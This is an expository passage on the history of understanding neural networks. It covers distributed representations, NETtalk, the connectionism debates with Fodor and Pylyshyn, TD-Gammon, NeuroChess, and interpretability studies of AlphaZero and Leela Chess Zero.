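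Finding the widest gap is a problem with no local minima, so support vector machines had the guarantee that backpropagation lacked. They were also about as accurate: in LeCun's 1998 comparison on handwritten digits, a support vector machine misread 1.1 percent and LeNet-5 misread 0.95 percent, although the support vector machine's design did not specify which points in the picture were neighbors. When the researchers added distorted copies of the digits to the training set, both error rates fell to 0.8 percent. Many researchers in 2000 therefore had good reason to prefer support vector machines for their better theory, and did so.

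Symbolic AI also continued, often under other names. Deep Blue won its 1997 match with search and a largely hand-tuned formula. Companies kept automating decisions with written rules but called them "business logic", and rules were central to network security. As late as 2011, the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to help select its papers and found few who were interested. The decisive change came after Hinton and two students won the 2012 image-recognition contest. A researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed put the margin at about ten percentage points.

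The third premise is therefore wrong about the 1990s if it means that neural networks had replaced symbolic programs. By 2000, people in speech recognition, language processing and character recognition had largely stopped writing rules and were fitting models to examples. This broader shift matters for the common argument because IBM's statistical speech recognizer had some of the opacity that people now associate with neural networks. According to Communications of the ACM, the weights in such systems do not correspond to documented pieces of knowledge, so the systems cannot explain their reasoning. Jelinek joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist, but the linguists were the people who could have given reasons for its rules.

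## Hidden units and whether a working network explains anything

Each number in IBM's speech recognizer represented something people could name, such as how often "speech" follows "recognize". Hidden units have no meaning assigned in advance, because training specifies what a network should output but not what the units between input and output should represent. From the mid-1980s, researchers examined trained networks to find out what their hidden units represented. Meanwhile, psychologists and philosophers argued about whether a working network could explain anything if nobody could interpret it.

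### Local and distributed representation

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes two ways units can represent things. In a *local representation* each thing has its own unit, while in a *distributed representation* each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

Suppose a network has to decide whether a string of letters is an English word, and it only ever receives "wig", "leg", "weg" and "lig". The table, adapted from one of their examples, gives each string a code of each kind. A 1 means the unit is on.

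| String | English word? | Local code (units 1, 2, 3, 4) | Distributed code (units W, L, I, E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wig | yes | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| leg | yes | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| weg | no | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 1 |
| lig | no | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 |

In the local code, if unit 1 is on, the string is "wig" and therefore a word. In the distributed code, units W, L, I and E are each on for one word and one nonword, so you can't tell from any one of them whether the string is a word. The answer depends on the combination, just as the staircase light depended on both switches. No weighted sum of the four units can separate the words from the nonwords, so the network needs further units that respond to pairs of letters, such as W together with I.

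W, L, I and E have names because a person assigned a letter to each, but training can also produce units that respond to a collection of things with nothing obvious in common. To decode a pattern of such units, a person has to know which collection each active unit responds to and then find the one thing the collections share.

Researchers accepted this inconvenience because distributed codes can represent more things with the same number of units. Four on-off units can represent only four things in a local code, but a distributed code can use all 16 of their patterns. Making each unit respond to a wider range of inputs can even make a code more precise. If each unit responds whenever a dot lies inside a certain circle on a screen, the pattern changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a circle, and a moving dot crosses more edges when the circles are larger. Doubling the radius of the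 circles doubles the accuracy. For a feature that varies in six ways, such as the position and orientation of an edge in space, it multiplies the accuracy by 32. This works only if there are few features and they are far apart.

Distributed codes also generalize automatically. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, learning that chimpanzees like onions changes weights that the gorilla pattern also uses, so the network becomes more likely to answer that gorillas like onions.

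Because a network stores many patterns in the same weights, nobody can point to the place where it stores a particular fact. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to connect 20 three-letter words with random meanings. It had 20 intermediate units, enough for one per word, but it spread each word over many units and used each unit for many words. It gave the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically caused slightly more mistakes on several words, not the loss of a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were exactly the meaning of a different word. People with deep dyslexia, a condition caused by brain damage, make similar mistakes and may read "peach" aloud as "apricot".

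### Hinton's family trees

People could interpret the weights in Samuel's checkers program because he had named the features himself. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed that people could sometimes also recognize features a network had learned on its own through backpropagation.

Hinton drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The trees contained 104 facts, expressed through 12 relationships such as father, wife and aunt. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to activate the output units for the right answers, Jennifer and Margaret. It had 24 input units for people and 12 for relationships, and each group fed its own six hidden units. These fed a second hidden layer of 12 units, which fed a third of six, which fed 24 output units, one per person, for a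 total of 576 connections.

Since every person had a separate input unit, nothing in the input indicated that Colin was English or that Charlotte was his sister. Hinton had deliberately removed such clues. He trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and tested it on the other four. He did this twice, with different random starting weights. One network got all four right, and the other got three.

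To see what the six hidden units for people had learned, Hinton plotted the weights that each received from all 24 people. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another marked a person's generation, with medium activity for the middle generation, and a third marked the branch of the family. Most of the units ignored nationality, so English people had nearly the same patterns of activity as their Italian counterparts, and what the network learned about one family helped it with the other.

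None of the six hidden units for people marked a person's sex, which at first seemed surprising. Hinton thought this was probably because the first person's sex made no difference to the answer. The relationship already determined the second person's sex, since an aunt is always a woman, and one of the six hidden units for relationships did nothing but predict it.

Hinton had made the weights easier to read by shrinking every weight by 0.2 percent after each correction, so that only the useful ones stayed large. But the shrinking sometimes split one job between two units with similar weights, because two weights of half the size have a smaller sum of squares than one full-sized weight. Hinton had also drawn the family trees himself, so he knew which features to look for. Someone who did not know that the data were about families would have found it much harder to recognize a unit that represented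 generations.

Hinton compared the network's features to terms scientists invent, such as "acid" and "base", which let them state simple laws about substances that look very different. But he added that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made up of a huge number of statistical "laws" that needed heavy computation to work out its predictions. He also knew of no general theory of how a learner should generalize from examples, so he could only show that the results were sensible in particular cases.

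### Inside NETtalk

NETtalk, a program that learned to pronounce English, was a harder test because its task was much less tidy. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave it seven letters at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. The standard version had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights.

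NETtalk could not simply have memorized a dictionary. Small random changes to the weights made little difference to its performance, which suggested that each weight needed only about 4 bits. The network therefore held about 80,000 bits, while storing the 20,012-word dictionary that Sejnowski and Rosenberg used took nearly 2 million. A version with 120 hidden units, trained on 1,000 common words, pronounced 77 percent of the sounds in the full dictionary correctly. It must have learned some of the regularities of English spelling, but its score did not show which ones.

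The researchers examined a network with 80 hidden units that had reached 95 percent accuracy on the 1,000 words. A typical letter strongly activated about 16 of these units. A few units had a clear role, including one that responded only to vowels. Most helped represent more than one regularity, so nobody could give them a simple name.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore looked at all 80 units together. They listed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as *c* pronounced like *k*, and calculated the average activity of every hidden unit for each pairing, which gave a list of 80 numbers per pairing. They then grouped the most similar lists and combined similar groups into larger ones until all the pairings formed a single tree. The main division in the tree completely separated vowels from consonants. Below that, the tree grouped vowels by letter and consonants more by how similar they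 sounded.

The researchers repeated this with three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and no unit in one network had an identifiable counterpart in another. Someone who had worked out what every unit did in one network would have had to start again with the next. But the trees were the same apart from some details, and all three divided vowels from consonants.

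The division between vowels and consonants is less of a discovery than it looks, because the researchers had partly built it into the correct outputs. The output units represented pronunciation features that the researchers had chosen. These units marked a height for most vowels but few consonants, and the stress units also treated the two groups differently. The network could hardly have produced such different outputs without treating vowels and consonants differently internally. The family-tree result is more impressive in this respect, since neither the input nor the output contained any information about generations.

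These two studies bear on whether small networks were already black boxes. Hinton's network could be partly understood by examining its units one at a time. Most units in NETtalk could not be understood this way, though it was still tiny by later standards, with about 32 times as many weights as Hinton's network. This gives some support to the view that the training method reduces understanding even in small systems. But NETtalk's task was also messier, and its researchers found an orderly pattern once they stopped looking for it in single units.

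### Do thoughts have parts?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought the choice between local and distributed codes made little difference, because both lacked something that thinking requires. They made this argument about the human mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988).

1. Thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
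2. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, which combine according to rules.
3. A network either has no parts that combine in this way, or has them only because someone has used it to build a symbolic system.
4. In the first case it cannot explain why thought is systematic. In the second, the symbolic system provides the explanation, and the network is only the hardware.

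Therefore connectionism is not an adequate theory of how people think.

Fodor and Pylyshyn supported the first premise by comparing a native speaker with someone who has memorized a phrase book. The second person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker has gaps like this, and they were prepared to bet that no animal does either. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can presumably also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

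To explain the third premise, they described two simple machines. The symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds one of the form "P and Q", it writes P. This one rule works for any P and Q, however complicated, because P is literally part of the expression. The connectionist machine has a unit for "A and B" with a connection to a unit for A. Turning on the first unit turns on the second, so this machine also gets from "A and B" to A. But the unit for A is not part of the unit for "A and B", and "C and D" needs a separate connection.

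Hinton's network had this limitation because it used one unit for Jennifer as the person in the question and a separate one for Jennifer as the answer. If the training facts had mentioned her only as an answer, the weights from her input unit would never have received a useful correction, and the network could not have learned who her nephew was. Hinton acknowledged that giving one person several codes looked like a serious flaw, but argued that a separate code for each role makes it easier to retrieve a whole fact from part of it.

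A connectionist might try to supply the missing parts with a set of features. "John loves Mary" could activate three units: John-as-subject, loves, and Mary-as-object. But if the network also has to represent "Bill hates Sally" at the same time, three more units turn on, and the same six would be on if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary. The network could have a special unit for being the one who loves Mary, but then it would need about as many units as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has about as many 20-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

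The second premise is the easiest to doubt, because people might learn to think systematically. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) reviews a book by the philosopher Andy Clark, who suggested that learning a systematic public language might be enough to make people's thinking systematic. Clark admitted that this was only a possibility. He also pointed out that Fodor himself thought symbolic theories had failed to explain how people draw on everything they know when deciding what to believe, so it was rather one-sided to reject networks for failing to explain a different ability.

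Today's language models are trained networks, and they easily handle both sentences about John and the girl. This is evidence that networks can learn to be systematic from text. It does not completely answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they wanted a theory on which people had to be systematic, and a network that learns this ability could in principle have failed to learn it.

### Rules as approximations

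Smolensky published the best-known connectionist alternative in the same year, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were already responding to it. In his view, symbolic theories describe the mind at too high a level. Each unit in a network stands for a feature finer than the concepts people consciously use, so the network uses a pattern over many units to represent what a symbolic program represents with one symbol. The exact laws apply to the units, and rules about concepts are only approximately true.

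Stich mentions an example that Smolensky used later, a network that represents situations involving coffee. The network has no single pattern for coffee, because each pattern also includes traces of the situation. It therefore cannot reuse a fixed "coffee" component in different representations the way a symbolic program would.

The rule that the *a* is long in English words ending in *-ave* is approximately true, since it holds for nearly all of them, including "gave" and "brave", but not for "have". A symbolic program could store the rule and list "have" as an exception. In NETtalk, every letter near the *a* contributed to the activity of the hidden units, and their combined effect determined the sound. With most first letters the sum favored the long vowel, and a network that had learned "have" must have had weights that made the sum favor the short vowel when the first letter was *h*.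 A person can summarize this behavior as a rule with an exception, but NETtalk stored neither and produced both sounds by the same calculation.

Smolensky called these influences soft constraints, because others can outweigh each one. He still thought rules were well suited to knowledge that people have to share, as in science and law, because different people can check whether someone has applied a rule correctly, and beginners can use it before they have any experience. An approximate rule can be useful in the same way as a law about gas pressure, which individual molecules do not follow.

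Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that symbolic theorists had for years used features finer than concepts, for instance in the study of speech sounds, and that such features did not supply the missing structure. "Has a handle" may belong to the definition of a cup, but it is not part of the concept in the way the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary".

Smolensky's account explains well why rules have exceptions, but not why thought is systematic. He admitted that it was far from clear whether networks had enough computational power for higher-level thinking. If he was right about the levels, though, an explanation of a network in familiar words will always be inexact, because an exact one would use features for which people have no words.

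### Is a working network a theory?

Connectionist psychologists often trained a network to do something people do, such as reading aloud, and then compared its mistakes with people's. McCloskey's *Networks and Theories* (1991) argued that such a network is neither a theory of how people do the task nor a simulation of a theory, although it may help researchers to develop one.

The psychologist Christopher Green took this argument further in the late 1990s in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, which starts from Mendel's genes. Mendel could not observe a gene, but each one in his theory was responsible for a particular trait. Each part of a symbolic model of the mind likewise has a particular job. A model of grammar, for example, contains a rule that attaches nouns to noun phrases because without it the sentences would come out wrong in a predictable way. But there is probably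 no particular reason why a network contains unit 123, and the network would probably work just as well without it.

Green imagined a historian who trains a network on the conditions before past uprisings until it correctly gives the outcome of each. The network has 72 hidden units, which the historian calls a distributed representation of the political situation. Green asked what the historian had learned about revolutions. The number of units doesn't show that revolutions involve 72 of anything, and if nobody can interpret the units, the historian has learned very little. Green suspected that networks succeeded partly because they had so many adjustable numbers, which would let them fit almost any data.

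Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, compares Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist with LOGINET2, a network he had built that learned to rewrite logical formulas. Both could turn "if *p* then *q*" into "not *p*, or *q*". A person could point to the part of the Logic Theorist's program that made this change. LOGINET2 used the same weights for this and all its other transformations, and Green could not describe in logical terms what its hidden units did.

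His network also counts against part of his argument. He trained LOGINET2 on 80 percent of the standard transformations, and it then performed the other 20 percent correctly. If it had merely used its many weights to fit the examples, there would be no reason to expect it to get the new cases right. LOGINET2 had evidently captured some of the structure of logic, although its designer could not say how.

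Green saw one way a network could count as a theory, if each unit were treated as a literal model of a nerve cell. The units would then not need to stand for anything in a person's thoughts, just as single nerve cells don't. But most connectionists were reluctant to make this claim, with good reason, because a typical unit excites some units and inhibits others, and few nerve cells in mammals do both.

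Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied that Green had mistakenly looked for the theory in the model, when theories come from scientists. In Goldsmith's view, a researcher experiments on a network much as a biologist experiments on an animal, and the theory is the researcher's conclusion about why the network behaves as it does. Because that theory is about general properties of networks, it does not have to justify unit 123.

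Goldsmith's best example is a study by David Plaut and Tim Shallice of networks that imitated deep dyslexia. They varied the number and arrangement of the units, the training procedure and other details. After damage, nearly all these versions made the same mixture of mistakes that patients make. In all these versions, word meanings had become stable patterns, and the network moved towards them from similar patterns, much as Hopfield's network came to rest in the nearest stored one. Damage could send the network to a neighboring pattern, so that "peach" produced the meaning of "apricot". This explains the mistake without mentioning any particular unit. On this view, finding that unit 123 is dispensable reveals something about the network and doesn't undermine the explanation.

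Goldsmith also drew on the psychologist Mark Seidenberg, who had distinguished in 1993 between descriptive theories, which summarize the data about one task, and explanatory ones, which derive the data from a few principles that have independent support. For Seidenberg, the explanation lay in the principles of how networks learn and process information, together with facts about the task. He and McClelland had built a network that learned to read words aloud. Their theory consisted of several general claims, not the network's list of weights. One was that a single process can handle regular words, exceptions and made-up words, whereas the traditional account required two.

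This is a good answer to the question about unit 123, but it depends on the principles. Goldsmith admitted that nobody yet understood them well, and that much of the research consisted of trying different designs to see what happened. The historian could use the same defense only after finding out what all successful versions of the revolution network had in common, which a single network that gets the right answers does not show.

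### What it would take to understand one answer

The dispute was about whether networks explain how people think, not whether the networks themselves can be explained. But each side had a standard for understanding, and these standards lead to different conclusions about a system like NETtalk, for example when someone wants to know why it pronounces the *a* in "have" correctly.

| Whose standard | What a person would need to know | Is this available for NETtalk? |
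|---|---|---|
| Fodor and Pylyshyn | the meaningful parts and the rules that combine them | no |
| Smolensky | how many small influences combine, with rules as a summary | the influences, yes, but not what most units stand for |
| Green | what each unit contributes and what would go wrong without it | for a few units, such as the one for vowels |
| Seidenberg and Goldsmith | the general principles by which such networks learn | in part |

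NETtalk comes closest to meeting the standard that helps least in explaining a single answer. If NETtalk made "have" rhyme with "gave", the principles could explain why such mistakes are likely, since many similarly spelled words have a long vowel. They would not explain why this network made the mistake when another, trained on the same words from different starting weights, did not.

Anyone with NETtalk's weights could work out its answer by hand. Only seven input units are on at a time, so a single letter involves about 2,700 of the 18,629 weights. At five seconds per weight, the calculation would take less than four hours. The person would then know every step that led to the short *a* in "have", but most of those steps would be adding numbers from units that nobody had been able to name.

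## Neural networks that play games: backgammon, chess and Go

NETtalk pronounced words and MYCIN diagnosed infections, so the two programs differed in task as well as method. Games allow a fairer comparison of how well people understood programs built with each method, because the rules of backgammon, chess and Go stayed the same when programmers replaced hand-written formulas with trained networks, and strong players could study both kinds of program.

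### Two networks for backgammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start, and a row of occupied points can block the way. The dice make deep search impractical. There are 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so each extra turn of lookahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A backgammon program therefore depends mainly on how well it evaluates positions.

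Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained two networks to play backgammon. The first, Neurogammon, learned by backpropagation from recorded expert games. Its inputs were the number of checkers on each point and features Tesauro designed to capture what experts look for. It won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad, though by human standards it was only a strong intermediate player. A network trained this way also copies the experts' mistakes, and *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) points out that experts had recently abandoned many beliefs that nearly all of them once held.

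Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. It estimated the likely result of every position it could reach and chose the move with the best estimate. Because its starting weights were random, early games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60.

TD-Gammon used *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects each estimate by comparing it with the next one, much as Samuel's checkers program had done. After each move, it changed every weight by

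*α* × (new estimate − old estimate) × *S*,

where *α* is a small learning rate and *S* measures how much the weight has influenced the estimates so far. To get *S*, the program adds up the weight's effects on all the estimates up to the old one. It counts the effect on the old estimate in full and multiplies earlier effects by *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step further back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the new estimate.

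Suppose *α* is 0.1, *λ* is 0.5, and a short game has three positions. The network estimates White's chance of winning at 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.8, and White wins, which counts as 1. A small increase in one particular weight would raise the three estimates by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 times that increase.

| Event | Change in estimate | *S* | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| second position | +0.1 | 0.4 | +0.004 |
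| third position | +0.2 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 | +0.008 |
| White wins | +0.2 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 | +0.010 |

The last correction of each game used the game's result, which doesn't depend on any estimate. This kept the estimates from being merely consistent with each other, as Samuel's fixed piece term had also done in his program.

### Results against experts

Tesauro first gave the network only the raw board position. With 40 hidden units and 200,000 training games, it played about as well as Neurogammon. He then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to create TD-Gammon 1.0, which was much stronger than any earlier backgammon program. Self-play alone had matched expert teaching, but the versions that challenged the best players also relied on hand-designed features. Version 2.1 had played 1.5 million training games, according to the web history *The Neural Network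 That Mastered Backgammon*.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | three top players, 1991 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | top players at the 1992 World Cup | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

These are small samples for a game with dice. Hans Berliner's hand-written program BKG had won a short match against the world champion in 1979, yet Robertie estimated that it would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against the best players. He estimated that TD-Gammon 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of them. His opinion is stronger evidence than TD-Gammon's score because he had also studied its moves.

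### How players learned from TD-Gammon

For 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by *slotting*. They used the 1 to put a lone checker where the opponent could easily hit it, hoping to build a strong position there if it was not hit. TD-Gammon rated *splitting* higher, which uses the 1 to advance one of the two rearmost checkers. Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, and a few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments. By 1995, slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

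The players relied on *rollouts* for this, not on the network's weights. In a rollout, a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. This can show that one move is better than another, but not why, so players had to work out the reasons themselves by comparing positions in which the program's choice had surprised them.

One such position came from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled a double 4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved of. TD-Gammon would have used half of the roll to move two rear checkers up together, forming a defensive anchor on a point that experts thought inferior. In its rollout, this play scored nearly a tenth of a point better, and many experts concluded that the anchor was generally better than they had realized. The reasoning was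 partly circular, because TD-Gammon had carried out the rollout itself. But rollouts by much weaker programs had usually proved reliable, and players had also tested the opening moves in tournaments.

The network's estimates of a position's value were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while choosing the best move often depends on smaller differences. It still ranked moves well because the positions a player can reach in one move are very similar. The network made nearly the same error on all of them, so the errors canceled out when it compared them.

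Tesauro could describe some of what the network had learned. In the first few thousand games it learned simple principles, such as that exposed checkers are bad, which a weighted sum like Shannon's can express. Later it learned that the value of a point depends on the rest of the board. The 7 point, for example, is useful for blocking early on but becomes a disadvantage once the other checkers are home. The weights of the 40-unit network also contained patterns roughly like the features a programmer might design. But Tesauro wrote that a complete understanding of the learning process was still far away.

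### Why chess was harder

Attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and Othello left a "lingering disappointment", according to Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver. *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*, by Sebastian Thrun, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, describes one of them, NeuroChess. Thrun gave its evaluation network 175 hand-designed features, supplied by Berliner, and up to 80 hidden units. He trained a separate network on 120,000 expert games to predict how a position would look two ply later. NeuroChess used these predictions to identify which features mattered. When a knight attacks the king and queen at once, for instance, the queen's position matters but the number of weak pawns does not. Without these predictions, the program might have needed a huge number of examples to learn this.

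NeuroChess used the search from GNU-Chess, a freely available program, so games between the two compared how they evaluated positions. When both searched two ply, NeuroChess won 316 of about 2,400 games, or 13 percent. Without the predictions, it won 239. When GNU-Chess searched four ply, NeuroChess won only 11.

NeuroChess played terrible openings. In one game, a version whose network had no hidden units brought its queen to the center within three moves, which exposes the queen to attack. Grandmasters usually do this only when the queen is safe, so in the grandmaster games used for training, a queen in the center was associated with winning. NeuroChess learned to value a central queen whether or not it was safe. Thrun explained the mistake by considering what the training games had in common.

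Several things made chess harder to learn than backgammon:

- Dice had varied TD-Gammon's training games. Without them, a program that plays itself may see only a narrow range of positions.
- Moving one chess piece by one square can turn a win into a loss, whereas networks tend to give similar positions similar scores.
- In chess, an evaluation that gives every position a score of zero contradicts itself only at the end of a game. To keep the network from settling on such an evaluation, Thrun had to make the final corrections 20 times larger.
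- Thrun's network took about 100 times as long to evaluate a position as an optimized weighted sum. Since each extra ply multiplies the work of a chess search by about six, this cost two or three ply of depth.

Hand-written evaluation therefore remained the best method in chess for two more decades.

### Networks take over evaluation, but search remains

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It had trained on human games and then against itself. Its successor AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then a leading program with a hand-written evaluation, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. (Players later found patterns that make strong Go networks lose badly.)

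AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the game's result. A procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search* uses the probabilities to decide which moves to explore and the predictions to score the positions it reaches. The search visits promising moves more often, and the program normally plays the most-visited move. The network then trains to predict how the search distributed its visits and how the game ended. This training can improve the network because the search usually favors better moves than the network's initial probabilities do.

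For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained a version of the program that ran 800 simulations through the game tree for each move of its practice games. Tesauro had guessed in 1995 that games without dice would need some artificial source of chance. AlphaZero had two such sources. It mixed random noise into the move probabilities and chose the first 30 ply of each practice game partly at random.

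AlphaZero's search is selective, like Shannon's type B, but it uses a network to select the moves it concentrates on. It examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish. Stockfish's developers instead kept their alpha-beta search and changed the evaluation. In 2020 they added a small network designed so that the program can update its first layer with little computation after each move, since a move changes only a few inputs. This avoided much of the delay that had put NeuroChess at a disadvantage. In 2023 they deleted the hand-written evaluation.

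This replacement is unusually good evidence for the common argument, because the task and the basic search stayed the same. Stockfish 8, released in 2016, could divide its score for a position into named parts such as mobility, king safety and threats. The network's score has no such parts. But people lost much less of their ability to explain Stockfish's moves than its scores, because even in 2016 each move depended on a search through many millions of positions, which nobody could follow.

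### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers now use the named parts of Stockfish 8, such as king safety, to describe networks. McGrath and colleagues looked for these concepts in AlphaZero's network, whose 20 layers each represent a chess position as 16,384 numbers. For each concept, they fitted a *probe*, a weighted sum of one layer's numbers, to predict it on up to 100,000 positions, then tested the probe on new ones. A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average.

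For Stockfish 8's total score, the probe reached more than 0.75 after ten layers. Probes also did well on concepts such as whether a player could capture the enemy queen or faced an immediate checkmate. They did badly on several concepts involving pawns. Probes generally did much worse on the raw board or an untrained network, so training had made this information easier to extract.

The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from the number of pieces of each type on each side. The best-fitting weights were close to the conventional piece values, which Shannon had taken from ordinary chess advice. AlphaZero had never been given that advice, so Shannon's values roughly summarize part of what it learned from playing.

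A probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. The results are also incomplete as a description of the network. The published version of the study (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that most concepts appeared in the first ten layers and that most of the patterns found in later layers remained unexplained.

AlphaZero's preferences among chess openings depended partly on chance. Researchers trained it four times from different random starting weights and compared the networks' replies in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one of these replies a probability of about 90 percent, while the other two gave it less than 8 percent and strongly preferred the alternative. Even someone who knew the design and training procedure completely could not have predicted which reply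 the next network would favor without running the training.

### Looking ahead without a search program

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. Even without search, its network plays at a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network considers future moves or only recognizes patterns in the current position. The version they studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, and components called *attention heads* carry information between squares.

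The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook move before choosing the knight move. The researchers tested this prediction in three ways.

Researchers altered a chess puzzle slightly so that the network preferred a different move, then copied the numbers for one square from that calculation into the original one. Replacing the middle-layer numbers for the square where the player's *second* move would land had a large effect, equivalent on average to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 percent to 13 percent. For the most important of the 61 squares that played no special part in the puzzle, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50 to about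 37 percent.

They also found an attention head that carried information from the square of the second move back to that of the first. They set one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less. A probe could read the player's second move from the network 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for an untrained copy.

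This is stronger evidence than probes alone can give, because the researchers changed the network's calculation and saw its choice of move change. But Jenner and colleagues used only 2.5 percent of the original puzzle collection, selecting puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead. They could not describe the network's full procedure or show that it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that the network does consider several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly with the position.

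Even when researchers find the right move inside the network, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in some earlier layer but not in the final output, along with 23,601 that the network solved. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were also present in the failures, so detecting them is not enough to predict that Leela will play the winning move.

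About 87 percent of these failures involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move. Its last layers seemed to make safer moves more likely, which is sensible in most positions. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the numbers in a late layer so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had failed. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

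When Samuel's checkers program rejected a sacrifice, people could read the rule that caused it. Sandmann and colleagues could measure Leela's preference for safety and counteract it, but they could not say exactly how the network implements it. With enough search, the complete Leela program finds the winning moves despite this preference.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised both him and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) treats the move as an example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked. Schut and colleagues tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero and teach it to people.

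The researchers compared the network's numbers along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those along worse lines, and looked for patterns that distinguished them. They kept a pattern only if positions illustrating it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improve. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the patterns. They then discarded those that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games.

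Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines and tried new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined share of correct solutions rose from 25 to 47 percent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The numbers are small, and a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

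In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn advance, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so a queen sacrifice would later work for White. The grandmaster understood the point once he saw the moves. The general idea was harder to put into words, and the researchers warned that their descriptions might not fully capture the concepts. Like the backgammon players who took up splitting, the grandmasters had to learn from the program's moves.

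## Generalization: what can be foreseen about a system that learned from examples

You can predict what a written program will do by working out what its rules imply, even if that would take centuries. A trained network's weights also determine its output for every input, but nobody chose them with any particular input in mind. People who train networks therefore usually ask how a network that does well on its training examples will do on cases it has never seen, which researchers call *generalization*.

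### Training error and test error

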